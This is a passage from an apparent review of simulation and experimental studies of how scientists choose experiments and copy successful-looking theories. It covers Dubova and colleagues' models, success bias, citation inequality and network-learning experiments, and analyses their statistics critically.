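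Varied data alone were not enough to produce accurate theories either. Agents that sought novelty collected the most varied data but the least representative, because looking for the unusual fills a sample with rare cases. Agents that chose experiments at random collected data that were both varied and representative. Dubova and colleagues also score theories on a representative sample of the ground truth, which favors random choice because it gives agents similar data. Random choice would lose some of this advantage in a field where it matters most to be right about rare situations, such as the conditions under which a bridge collapses, because an average over typical cases would be the wrong score.

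Dubova and colleagues checked whether the result was ordinary overfitting, in which a theory follows the quirks of its data too closely, by comparing perceived and actual error across all their simulations. The two tended to rise and fall together (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.35), probably in part because hard worlds raise both errors. Still, a group's fit to its data was a fair guide to its actual error when compared with that of other groups using the same strategy. It ranked groups wrongly only when they had chosen their experiments differently. The researcher who settled on 11 did not overfit her data, but her choice of experiments had given her the wrong data.

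### Varied theories and shared data

Dubova and colleagues measured how much the theories in a group differed, both in their internal weights and in their predictions for 10,000 points drawn from the ground truth. On both measures, groups with more varied theories had higher actual error, and confirmation-seekers had the most varied theories. This seems to conflict with the case for transient diversity, but Dubova and colleagues don't offer it as a refutation, because their model lacks features that the case depends on. For example, its agents can't abandon a promising option too early, because they have no fixed set of options to choose from.

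The confirmation-seekers' theories probably varied because their data covered so little. The agents collected very similar data, so their disagreement can't have come from seeing different parts of the world. More likely, their theories agreed about the narrow region they had all sampled and differed arbitrarily elsewhere, where they had no data. A community could therefore have many theories and little evidence to choose between them, and an observer who counted the theories would mistake it for a healthy one. Varied data, however, did go with better theories.

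The agents also learned from one another in seven ways, ranging from pooling data to averaging their theories. Whichever they used, choosing experiments at random produced the best theories or nearly the best, so neither exchanging data nor adopting one another's theories made up for a narrow choice of experiments. If everyone samples the same region, a colleague's data mostly repeat one's own.

Dubova and colleagues warn against comparing the seven kinds of social learning with one another, because they gave agents different amounts of data and training. In a group of ten, each agent collects about 30 of the 300 observations, but if the group pools its data, each agent's theory is trained on all 300. Any advantage of pooling could therefore come from having ten times as much data. The difference between sharing data and sharing theories matters a great deal in other models, but to study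 it here, a modeller would first have to equalise the amounts of data and training.

### What does it mean to choose at random?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people read charts, discussed the preprint in a 2022 blog post, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* She found the idea of random sampling compelling because her own field has a similar problem. Visualisation researchers regularly complain that their design principles fit a narrow class of perception experiments and little else. Each researcher makes many small choices about tasks, data and participants, and tends to repeat those made in earlier experiments.

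Her main doubt was practical. To choose an experiment at random, a researcher must first decide which experiments to choose from, and that already requires a theory, even if a vague one. In the simulation, the program gives the agents a complete list of dimensions, so much of the theoretical work is already done when random choice does best. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to measure is part of what a theory does, and that their results don't address it.

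Hullman also suspected that people who tried to choose at random would fail to. People who make up random sequences include too few repetitions, so a scientist's "random" experiments might look more like novelty-seeking, which did worse than true random choice in the simulations. In reply, Dubova accepted that nobody can experiment without any theory, but added that perfect falsification may be just as hard to carry out, since an experiment that severely tests one scientist's theory may not test a colleague's at all.

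A more modest proposal is to define a set of cases openly and sample from it. Hullman took an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who criticised research on overconfidence for relying on trick questions, such as whether Rome or New York lies further south. Most people get this wrong because they think of Rome as warmer. Researchers who drew their questions from all pairs of large cities would measure how overconfident people usually are, rather than how easily trick questions fool them.

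A similar problem arose in behavioural game theory, according to a reader's comment on Hullman's post. About twenty years earlier, researchers had disagreed over whether people's choices match a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Each side's experiments kept supporting its view because it chose games that suited that view. Researchers then proposed testing the prediction on randomly selected games. The comment is a recollection, not a study, but it describes Dubova and colleagues' mechanism among real scientists, with both sides collecting honest data.

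### A replication with models of the human mind

Gaussian clusters and neural networks are a long way from most scientific work, where researchers often fit simple statistical models to the results of controlled experiments. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested the same idea in that setting in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). Their ground truths were four established models of how people categorise objects, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed colour word (the Stroop task) and switch between tasks. The theory was a logistic regression, a standard formula that predicts the probability of a response from the experimental conditions.

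The simulations had no social learning. A single program began with ten observations and then went through 50 cycles, choosing ten new conditions and refitting its theory in each. Musslick and colleagues compared random choice with novelty-seeking, falsification, a crucial-experiment strategy that tested conditions where two versions of the theory made different predictions, and a strategy that tested conditions where the theory's predictions were most uncertain. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs.

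The table gives the theory's average squared error when experiments were chosen at random, and how much higher or lower the error was with two of the other strategies.

| Model of cognition | Error with random choice | Falsification | Crucial experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categorisation | 0.074 | +25% | +39% |
| Choice between gambles | 0.395 | −2% | +1% |
| Stroop task | 0.231 | +4% | +4% |
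| Task switching | 0.047 | +23% | +37% |

Crucial experiments did worse than random choice in all four cases, and falsification did worse in three. Novelty-seeking always did about as well as random choice, and so did choosing experiments where the theory's predictions were least certain, except on the Stroop task. Musslick and colleagues conclude that random choice is a good rule of thumb when the ground truth is unknown, but that the best strategy depends on what is being studied.

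Falsification performed best only for choices between gambles, and that result means little. The theory there predicted probabilities, and always predicting 50% would give an average squared error of at most 0.25. All five strategies ended with errors near 0.39. A logistic regression evidently couldn't describe these choices, and falsification only slightly reduced the error of a bad theory.

This replication also answers part of an objection to the original study. Popper wanted scientists to make risky predictions about untested situations, but Dubova and colleagues' falsifiers search only near failures they have already found. Musslick and colleagues' falsifier comes closer to Popper's idea. It trains a small neural network to predict where the theory's error will be largest, and it can choose any condition, including one far from all its data. Random choice still did better three times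 out of four. Part of the objection remains, because neither program can deduce a surprising consequence from a theory and build an experiment around it, as a physicist can.

Musslick and colleagues also blame narrow sampling, and their plots show that falsification and crucial experiments were concentrated in small regions of the possible conditions. Their statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker. They infer that varied data helped from a correlation of 0.51 between a theory's final error and the variance of the observations behind it, but a positive correlation means that more varied data went with larger errors. The correlation probably reflects differences between the four models of cognition, since the model of choices between gambles gave both the most varied observations and by far the largest errors.

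Within single models, the variance of the observations was a poor predictor of success. When the program studied categorisation by testing what it was least sure about, its observations varied over 90% less than those from random choice, but its theory was just as accurate. In the one case where falsification did best, its observations varied about 84% less. A narrow range of results therefore need not be harmful if the experiments provide information the theory lacks.

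### When a theory is a good guide

Dubova and colleagues accept that carefully chosen data can speed up learning. If 16-year-olds happen to be of average height for the population, a researcher can estimate the average quickly by measuring only them. But she needs to know this beforehand, and if she is wrong, her estimate will be wrong however many 16-year-olds she measures. Dubova and colleagues call such strategies fragile.

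Statisticians who design experiments face the same difficulty. In Bayesian experimental design, a researcher uses a model to work out which experiment should be most informative. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that she relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret the result, so a wrong model harms both steps. According to *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026), a learner with a wrong model may also keep sampling regions that the model already rates as informative. Dubova and colleagues' agents always have a wrong model, because three or six hidden units can't capture a world of 30 clusters in 100 dimensions, however good the data.

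A model of roughly the right form can make chosen experiments far better than random ones. For many enzymes, the speed of a reaction follows the formula

$$r=\frac{VC}{K+C},$$

where $C$ is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme acts on, $V$ is the top speed and $K$ is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half that speed. Suppose that $V=10$ and $K=1$, and that a chemist can set $C$ anywhere from 0 to 100. If she chooses at random, about nine experiments in ten will have $C$ above 10, where the speed is always between 9.1 and 9.9. They tell her a lot about $V$ and very little about $K$. A chemist who knows the formula will run some experiments at low concentrations, and a handful may be enough.

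Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, built an automated system that works this way. On a benchmark of simulated enzyme reactions, it keeps several candidate formulas and runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most, which is a crucial experiment in Lakatos's sense. After 15 experiments, it had recovered the enzyme formula above with an error of 0.002, below the pass mark of 0.05. On a reaction that follows a different law, it settled on a formula of the wrong form and failed. The system has two advantages over Dubova and colleagues' agents. The true law in its benchmark is a compact formula that holds everywhere, so what it learns at one concentration applies at others. And when no candidate fits well, it uses a language model to propose new formulas, whereas the agents can only adjust the numbers in their networks, not change the kind of theory they hold.

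Random choice also benefits in Dubova and colleagues' model because every experiment yields a real observation from one of the clusters. In many sciences, most experiments picked at random would show nothing. If regularities appeared in only one possible experiment in a thousand, 300 random experiments would miss all of them about 74% of the time. A theory that suggested roughly where to look, or even a habit of choosing experiments similar to earlier successes, could then help a great deal.

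Another idealisation is that the agents measure everything without error. In a real laboratory, an observation that a theory explains badly is often a mistake, so falsifiers might end up investigating faults in their equipment. Noise also makes experiments worth repeating, and agents who choose at random from a large space seldom repeat one. It isn't clear which strategy noise would harm more. Musslick and colleagues did include noise, but too little to settle this question.

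The model also scores every theory against the whole ground truth, so it doesn't reward specialisation. A biologist who understands one family of proteins can succeed without explaining the rest. Dubova and colleagues concede that groups of specialists might do better than their scores suggest, but reply that even a narrow specialty, such as colour perception in adults, contains more than one kind of regularity. The confirmation-seekers probably weren't dividing the work among themselves either, since members of the same group collected increasingly similar observations.

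In their later model, where part of the world is noise, Louis and Dubova tested each theory only on the region nearest to where its community had been collecting data. Theories still looked better than they were, even when agents never learned from one another. This answers the worry that the gap between perceived and actual success came from judging specialists unfairly. But they didn't repeat the comparison of the seven strategies, so the result doesn't show that random choice would still do best.

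These limits matter for any advice to scientists. Dubova and colleagues question whether funders and journals should favour theory-motivated experiments, but they don't tell individual researchers to avoid them, since such experiments may be quicker, easier or simpler to publish. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a news release about the journal article, Dubova said it was too early to abandon carefully designed experiments. A less drastic precaution is to run some experiments under conditions chosen without using any theory, and to judge theories on those results as well as on the results of theory-guided experiments.

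## Adopting theories that look successful

Dubova and colleagues compared ways of choosing experiments, but could not fairly compare the ways their agents learned from one another. Louis and Dubova's model extends theirs and concentrates on success bias, the tendency to adopt theories that look successful. A cosmologist trying to explain dark matter would naturally start with the theories that look most promising, and hiring committees and funders also reward apparent success. But a theory can look good for a long time without being good. Alzheimer's researchers spent decades concentrating on amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, and then a string of clinical trials failed. Louis and Dubova cite this as a case of a field misjudging its theories, though the case doesn't show that copying caused the mistake.

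### Specialists in a noisy world

Each simulation has between 20 and 200 agents, compared with five or ten in the earlier model. Together the agents run 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. In each experiment, an agent chooses a combination of settings for the variables and observes a single value. The world has at most eight variables instead of 20 or 100, but experiments outside the patterned regions return only noise.

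The theories are again autoencoders, now with three to eight hidden units. In a large community, each agent has little evidence to fit its autoencoder with. With 200 agents, each runs about 12 experiments, while a network with eight inputs and eight hidden units has 64 weights in its first layer alone.

Agents can now specialise. Each agent has a scope, which is an estimate of where its theory applies. The program builds this estimate from the places the agent has sampled, giving more weight to those where the theory predicted well. The agent prefers to run its next experiments inside its scope. An agent with a narrow scope keeps returning to places where its theory has worked, much like the earlier confirmation-seekers, while one with a wide scope explores more.

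Communities form through copying. The program records a link whenever one agent copies from another, and every five rounds it identifies communities as clusters of agents with many links to one another. Agents may prefer to deal with members of their own community, so early copying can influence who learns from whom later. The strength of this preference, the community bias, ranges from 0.5 (none) to 1 (agents copy only within their own community).

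### Choosing whom to copy

The program randomly pairs agents to swap data, apart from any preference for pairs from the same community, so success does not affect which agents swap data.

Theory adoption depends on success and takes three steps. The program first chooses an adopter, the agent that will change its theory. An agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to $e^{\ell/T}$, where $\ell$ is its loss, the average error of its theory on the collected data. The temperature $T$ controls success bias. At a low temperature, the agent with the worst-fitting theory is nearly always chosen, and at a high one the choice is close to random.

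The program then chooses a source for the adopter to copy from. The probability of choosing agent $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/T}\,b_i}{\sum_k e^{q_k/T}\,b_k},\qquad q_i=\max_j \ell_j-\ell_i.$$

The score $q_i$ measures how much better agent $i$'s theory fits than the worst theory. The factor $b_i$ equals the community bias if agent $i$ belongs to the adopter's community, and one minus the community bias otherwise.

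Suppose an adopter can copy from three members of its community, whose theories have losses of 10, 12 and 20 and scores of 10, 8 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$, $e^{8}\approx 2{,}981$ and $e^{0}=1$, so the adopter copies the best theory 88% of the time. At a temperature of 10, the weights are about 2.72, 2.23 and 1, and the best theory's share falls to 46%. The table also shows how often the program would pick each of the three as the adopter if it had to choose among them.

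| Loss | Source, $T=1$ | Source, $T=10$ | Adopter, $T=1$ | Adopter, $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 46% | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 12 | 12% | 37% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 17% | 99.96% | 55% |

Community bias can outweigh a theory's success. If the best theory belongs to an outsider, the community bias is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the adopter copies the best theory only 45% of the time and the second-best theory 55%.

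One temperature governs both choices, so stronger success bias makes theories that look successful more attractive and also puts more pressure on holders of theories that look unsuccessful to change. The simulations therefore can't show which of these causes an effect.

The probabilities given by the formula also depend on the differences between losses, so the same temperature can mean strong bias in one world and weak bias in another. If the three losses were 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, the adopter would copy the best theory only 46% of the time at a temperature of 1.

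In the last step, the adopter copies some of the source's hidden units, along with their weights. Two networks may store the same regularity in different positions, so the program first matches up similar units. The better the source's theory looks, the more units the adopter copies, up to a limit that varies between half and all of its units.

Louis and Dubova describe the loss in two ways. In one, each agent measures its theory's error on its own data, and in the other, the program ranks agents by their error on the data the community has collected. The difference matters because agents specialise. If each agent uses only its own data, one that has sampled an easy region will have a low loss, and agents from harder regions will copy its theory, which may be useless there.

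### A gap in every run

Louis and Dubova drew the main settings at random for each of their 2,301 simulations, so that no result would depend on one particular choice. They measured actual success on 1,000 new points from the ground truth, testing each agent only on the points nearest to its community's average sampling position. These could include points in regions that nobody had studied.

Perceived success was higher than actual success in all 2,301 runs, according to the reported test statistic. The same was true of all but one of 268 runs without social learning. The gap grew with the number of variables (Spearman's rank correlation 0.82). Actual success fell as the problems became harder, while perceived success stayed about the same.

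Some gap is normal for any learner, because a theory fits the data that shaped it better than it fits new data. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity five times, the measurements have a variance of 100, and her theory is their average. Her average squared error will be about 80 on her own five measurements and 120 on new ones. With 50 measurements, the two figures are 98 and 102. As *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) explains, the statistician Bradley Efron called this difference "optimism". Neural networks are particularly prone to it. In experiments reported in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025), a network's optimism grew substantially as it trained.

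The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because Louis and Dubova measure perceived success by mean absolute error and actual success by mean absolute percentage error, and they describe no step that puts the two on one scale. If the true value is 20 and a theory predicts 30, the absolute error is 10 and the percentage error is 50%. The percentage is the larger number whenever the true value is between 0 and 100. If the simulated values are in that range and the analysis subtracts one measure from the other without rescaling, a theory would show a gap even when tested twice on the same data, and a positive gap in every run would be unsurprising. Louis and Dubova have published their simulation code, which should show whether it rescales the measures.

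Comparisons within one measure are safer. If actual success falls with complexity and perceived success does not, the agents get no warning that they are doing worse on harder problems, whatever the units. Percentage errors still need care, because they become very large when the true value is close to zero, and changing the number of variables might affect how often that happens.

Louis and Dubova also conclude that success bias widens the gap. The difference is statistically clear but small. Their test statistic implies that a random run from the quarter with the strongest success bias has a larger gap than a random run from the quarter with the weakest about 57% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. If we compare halves instead of quarters, the figure is 54%.

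### A higher floor and a lower ceiling

The effect of success bias on theories depends on which theories we look at. The table gives the correlation between success bias and four measures of success. A positive number means theories were better where success bias was stronger.

| Measure of success | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Average perceived success | 0.17 |
| Average actual success | −0.05 |
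| Actual success of the best quarter of theories | −0.57 |
| Actual success of the worst quarter of theories | 0.36 |

Success bias accounted for about a third of the variation between runs in the quality of the best theories, but only 0.3% of the variation in average quality. On average, it made theories look slightly better but did not improve their actual quality.

Copying can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose four agents have theories with errors of 60, 90, 110 and 140. If all of them adopt the theory with an error of 60, the average error drops from 100 to 60. If they all adopt the same theory, picked at random, the error still averages 100 over many runs, but the gap between best and worst disappears. On average, the best error rises from 60 to 100 and the worst falls from 140 to 100. The simulated communities look more like the second case, which suggests that apparent success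 was a poor guide to which theories were worth copying.

Among the worst quarter of theories, the median error was 114 in the 576 most strongly biased communities and 168 in 946 communities that Louis and Dubova class as having no success bias. For the best quarter, they selected 144 strongly biased communities that were good at recognising quality, but even these had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in the unbiased communities.

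The runs labeled "no success bias" still had some, because every run had a finite temperature. If these 946 runs are the ones with the highest temperatures, they include some at about 1.1. At that temperature, an adopter in the example with losses of 10, 12 and 20 would still copy the best theory about 85% of the time. The label is reasonable only if losses in the simulations differed by much less than in the example.

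The best theories were worse in the biased communities than in the unbiased ones. Louis and Dubova consider this a serious loss, since they think scientific progress depends more on its best theories than on its worst. But the agents could identify the best theories only by their perceived success.

### Why the best theories got worse

Louis and Dubova offer three overlapping explanations. One is that agents who copy the same few theories stop exploring alternatives. To measure this, they compared community members' predictions about the region those members studied. The median difference was 5.5 with strong success bias and 20.7 with weak bias. The weights inside the agents' networks converged much less (5.0 with strong bias and 5.2 with weak bias), so agents came to make nearly the same predictions even though their networks still differed somewhat.

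Louis and Dubova found that greater diversity went with better theories, the opposite of what Dubova and colleagues found. Dubova and colleagues compared all the agents in a group, even on regions where none of them had data. Louis and Dubova compared only agents in the same community, who study the same region, so more of the variation between their theories may come from real alternatives.

Another explanation is that communities misjudge quality. Louis and Dubova measured each agent's influence by counting the agents who had copied from it, the agents who had copied from those agents, and so on, giving less weight to more distant links. For each run, they then calculated the correlation between influence and actual success, which they call evaluative accuracy. A high correlation means that more influential agents tend to have better theories.

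Where success bias was strong, evaluative accuracy helped. When the correlation was 0.1 higher, error was about 10 points lower for the worst quarter of theories and about 5 points lower for the best quarter. Where there was no success bias, accuracy made no detectable difference, since agents did not act on their judgments. Even with good judgment, the best theories in biased communities were worse than the best in unbiased ones, probably because unbiased communities had tried a wider range of theories.

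The remaining explanation is overfitting. Suppose theory A has an error of 5 on its holder's data and 6 on new data. Theory B fits the noise in its holder's data, so its error is 1 on that data and 15 on new data. At a temperature of 1, an adopter choosing between them copies B 98% of the time.

Networks with more hidden units can memorise more. In the simulations, extra units widened the gap between perceived and actual success (rank correlation 0.28) and lowered evaluative accuracy (−0.19). With eight hidden units, the model's maximum, influence had no detectable relation to actual quality.

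Selection can exaggerate success even without overfitting. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the problem in randomised experiments, where the estimate for whichever option looks best tends to be too high. This is known as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it in systems that test several changes to a language model and keep the one that scores best. If the scores contain only random error, the winner's score is too high on average by

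$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of $K$ scores typically exceeds the average. The top-scoring candidate's real advantage over the average is typically $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$.

The formula shows why success bias can improve the theories scientists choose while also increasing the illusion that those theories are better than they are. Suppose that half of the variance in scores is real. The best-looking of 20 theories then scores about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and half of that advantage is luck. With 200 theories, the best-looking one scores 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so both its real advantage and the exaggeration are larger. If none of the variance is real, as might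 be nearly true for networks with eight hidden units, the whole advantage is luck. In Louis and Dubova's model, agents also score theories on the data used to train them, which adds overfitting to the winner's curse.

The three explanations don't have equal support. Louis and Dubova set the number of hidden units at random in each run, so its effects in the model are causal. Diversity and evaluative accuracy are outcomes of a run, so something else, such as an easier world, could have improved them as well as the theories. Testing the diversity explanation would require communities that still copy theories that look successful but have a rule that protects rival theories.

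The agents also don't take the ordinary precaution of testing a theory on new data. A researcher with enough data can set some aside, fit her theory to the rest and judge it on the part she set aside. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) recommends this, but warns that it may not be reasonable where data are expensive, as in medicine. Before copying a colleague's theory, an agent in the model could test it on observations that neither of them had used, which would immediately expose theory B.

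Testing on held-out data would not expose every illusion, though. The researcher in the earlier blood-pressure example who mostly tested younger patients could hold out half of her patients, and her theory would still pass because that half would be mostly young too. This corrects for reusing data but not for sampling too narrowly. Louis and Dubova point out that scientists can't easily tell from their own evidence how far it misleads them. That is true of narrow sampling, but scientists can measure overfitting with the data they already have.

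### Tuning a community to look good

Louis and Dubova next asked which strategy a community would choose if it wanted its theories to appear successful. They used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries some settings, estimates from the results which others might work well, and tries those. The search could adjust success bias, community bias, how often agents interact and the number of hidden units. They ran it in six worlds that differed in complexity and in how densely patterns filled the space. In each world, it tried 20 settings spread across the whole range, then 20 chosen based on earlier results. It scored each setting by the community's median perceived success, averaged over three simulations.

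The search settled on strong success bias and the maximum of eight hidden units. It did not favor any particular level of community bias, and it only slightly favored particular rates of interaction between agents. The last four settings it tried in each world were at the 81st percentile of randomly chosen settings for perceived success, but only the 32nd for actual success.

Louis and Dubova give the median temperature in this search as 0.14 in the first phase and 0.67 in the second, but these figures make more sense as negative base-10 logarithms of the temperature. The actual medians would then be about 0.72 and 0.21, so the search moved towards stronger success bias, as the paper concludes. Read literally, the figures would imply the opposite. The logarithmic reading also fits the range of the search, which covered temperatures from 0.05 to 10 on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint of that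 range is 0.71, whose negative logarithm is 0.15, almost exactly the figure for the first phase.

Success bias may not be the main reason for the poor actual results. The search raised both success bias and the number of hidden units, but in the 2,301 random runs, success bias hardly changed average actual success, while extra hidden units made theories worse. The larger networks probably caused much of the problem, although strong success bias may have added to it by spreading overfitted theories. A second search with the number of hidden units fixed would separate the two effects. The number of units is not a social strategy, since an agent working alone could also choose a theory that is too flexible.

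The experiment also doesn't show that scientists who pursue their own success would end up with these settings. The search chose one strategy for the whole community and scored it by the community's median. A real scientist chooses only for herself, and her best choice depends on what the others do. If all her colleagues copy the leading theory, she may gain more by working on something else, as Kitcher's chemists did when they moved to the less crowded method.

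Every agent in a run has the same success bias, which Louis and Dubova list among the model's limitations. Mixed communities did best in some of the landscape models, including Pöyhönen's. A minority of individualists here might preserve the best theories while everyone else discards the worst, but runs with a uniform bias can't test this.

### The comparison with citations

Strong success bias concentrates influence, because everyone copies the same few agents. Louis and Dubova measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the tuned communities, the coefficient for how often agents had supplied theories to others averaged 0.69.

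They compared this with citations, a rough indicator of real scientists' influence. In each of five fields they sampled 20,000 articles published between 2000 and 2020, divided each article's citations equally among its authors and added up each author's shares. The coefficients were 0.63 for genetics, 0.64 for physical chemistry, 0.72 for physics, 0.73 for cognitive science and 0.80 for astrophysics. Because 0.69 falls inside this range, Louis and Dubova suggest that some of the inequality in science might come from scientists optimising for perceived success. They add that citations have other causes, such as a paper's age and the habits of its field, and that some citations are critical.

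The match is weak evidence, partly because very different communities can have the same Gini coefficient. If five scientists supplied theories 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 times, the coefficient would be 0.64. It would also be 0.64 if they supplied theories 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 times, although one scientist supplied most of the theories in the first community and two supplied all of them in the second.

The coefficient also changes with the number of papers and citations. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated literatures in which a top paper's advantage over a weak one never changed. Measured inequality still fell as the literature grew. When they corrected for this in real data, most of the apparent differences between four broad fields disappeared. The range that Louis and Dubova used may therefore partly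 reflect field size, and they compare a model of at most 200 agents with thousands of authors.

The Gini coefficient also depends on which scientists are counted. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) calculated a coefficient of 0.885 for citations to scientists at Princeton. It fell to 0.802 when they left out everyone with fewer than 500 citations and counted only the citations above that level. The drop is almost half the range across Louis and Dubova's five fields.

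Values around 0.69 are also common. Frahm and Shepelyansky found coefficients between 0.68 and 0.80 at eight universities, and *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports averages of about 0.67 for the papers of academic institutions and 0.58 for those of journals. A model that produces substantial inequality of any kind has a fair chance of producing a similar value.

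Other mechanisms can also produce the inequality. Frahm and Shepelyansky fitted their curves with an equation from physics that describes how energy is distributed among interacting waves. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Copied citations create renowned papers?*, modeled scientists who pick three papers at random, cite them and copy each of those papers' references with a probability of one quarter. No paper in this model is better than any other. The model predicts that about 40 of 24,000 papers will receive at least 500 citations, and 44 did in the real data from the journal *Physical Review D*.

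Their formulas imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.83 between papers in a very large literature. This isn't directly comparable with a coefficient between authors, but it shows that severe inequality can arise without anyone recognising success. The scientists in the model copy references from whatever paper they happen to pick, so a paper that already has many citations appears in more reference lists and collects still more.

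*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) accepts that data on scientists' careers contradict purely random citing, and proposes instead that the chance of copying a citation rises with the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. An author's past success can then influence later citations, but through reputation rather than how well a theory fits the data. Reputation is one of the influences that Louis and Dubova deliberately left out of their model.

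Louis and Dubova compared the real figures only with those from communities tuned for perceived success. If communities with randomly chosen settings also often gave coefficients between 0.63 and 0.80, the match would not be evidence of what scientists are optimising. Even if success bias does cause unequal citations, the coefficient can't show whether the most cited theories are the wrong ones, because citations would also be very unequal in a field whose scientists all recognised and followed the best theory.

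## Evidence from experiments and publication records

Besides citation figures, modellers have pointed to historical episodes, such as the long neglect of the bacteria that cause ulcers. In *Social epistemology of science as theoretical social science*, Koskinen, Kuorikoski and colleagues review why a few episodes can't settle much. A philosopher who picks an episode because it fits her theory should expect the fit, and one who starts from the episode has no basis for generalising from it. They still value close studies of single cases, which can show how one event led to another, but they regard claims about what makes communities reliable as empirical claims that need other evidence too. That evidence includes laboratory experiments with networks of people and the record of published papers.

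### People searching in networks

Like a modeller, an experimenter who invents a problem knows its answer and decides who sees whose results. But the participants choose how to search and whom to copy, so experiments can test the rules that modellers have to assume.

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, asked people to guess numbers. Participants could see the scores for their own guesses and those of their neighbours in the network. On easy problems, groups with many long-range links did best, because a good guess soon reached everyone. When the problem called for broader exploration, groups made up of local cliques did best. Members of a group also tended to converge on the same answer even when another was equally good. These results agree with Lazer and Friedman's simulations, in which networks that spread information slowly reached better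 answers to complex problems.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people spent 15 rounds looking for the most valuable spot on a map. Each player saw the choices and scores of three others. The eight networks differed only in who was linked to whom, and so in how far information had to travel. The average distance between two players ranged from 2.2 steps in the most compact network to 3.9 in the most stretched-out one. Groups in the compact networks scored higher, even on a map with the features that were supposed to favour networks that spread information slowly.

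Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, suggest that the copying rule explains the disagreement. They simulated 100 agents on NK landscapes with 15 choices, running each setting 1,000 times. In each round, an agent looked at a few colleagues' solutions and considered either the best or the most common one. The agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its current one, and otherwise tried changing one of its choices. On complex landscapes, agents that considered the best solution did better in networks that spread information slowly, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but agents that considered the most common solution did better in fast networks.

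Suppose five of the 100 agents hold a new solution better than everyone else's. An agent who looks at three random colleagues has about a 14% chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 0.7% chance of seeing it at least twice. If agents adopt a solution only when two of the three colleagues share it, the new one spreads very slowly at first, and the others keep exploring in the meantime. A fast network then does little harm and helps good solutions spread. If agents instead copy the best solution they see, it spreads quickly, and only a slow network leaves them time to find something better.

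When agents looked at only three colleagues, copying the most common solution gave the better long-run results in every network Barkoczi and Galesic tried. This seems to contradict Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that conformity usually does harm, but the researchers in their model would use a treatment they thought was worse to match their neighbours. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents compare payoffs before they switch and never adopt a popular solution that is worse than their own.

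Mason and Watts's players do seem to have copied in this way, since they were disproportionately likely to take up a solution when two or three of their neighbours already had it. Barkoczi and Galesic got the same reversal on a landscape like the one in the experiment. However, they don't know exactly which rules the players followed, and they worked out their explanation after the results were known. A direct test would have to make some groups copy the best solution and others the most common one.

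The task matters as well as the copying rule. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player began with six ingredients and mixed three at a time. Unknown to the players, the ingredients belonged to two types, and mixing all three of either type scored 48 points, the highest score available at the start. Each of these two mixtures unlocked a new ingredient that opened a separate path of further discoveries, A or B. After the third discovery on each path, players could go further only by combining the two paths.

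Derex and Boyd divided the students into 24 groups of six. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 trials, then took turns visiting other pairs for a few trials.

Of the 12 fully connected groups, six made the third discovery on path A and four made it on path B, but none made both. Seven of the 12 groups of pairs made both, and all seven went on to combine them. If the connections had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling among the groups of pairs would have been about 0.2%. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they stopped improving after 35 trials.

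In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Louis and Dubova build the same success bias into their agents. In fully connected groups, this bias put all six players on the same path, and nobody well along path A switched to path B because starting again would have lost them points. In the other groups, each pair chose its own path. Derex and Boyd report that all three pairs chose the same path in three of these 12 groups, the quarter expected if each pair had chosen between A and B by tossing a coin.

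Mason and Watts's players could not get locked in like this. They could choose any spot on the map at any time, so one lucky choice could move a group off a mediocre solution. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their own task, because new inventions depend on earlier ones. They also point out that their players could copy a discovery perfectly, whereas small isolated communities in real life sometimes lose knowledge. They therefore expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best.

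Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians for eight trials. In each trial, two groups worked on the same problem of choosing which variables to include in a model that made predictions from complex data. One trial, on a company's weekly sales, had 14 variables and therefore 16,384 possible models. Players in one group saw the four best models in the whole group, while players in the other were arranged in a ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours.

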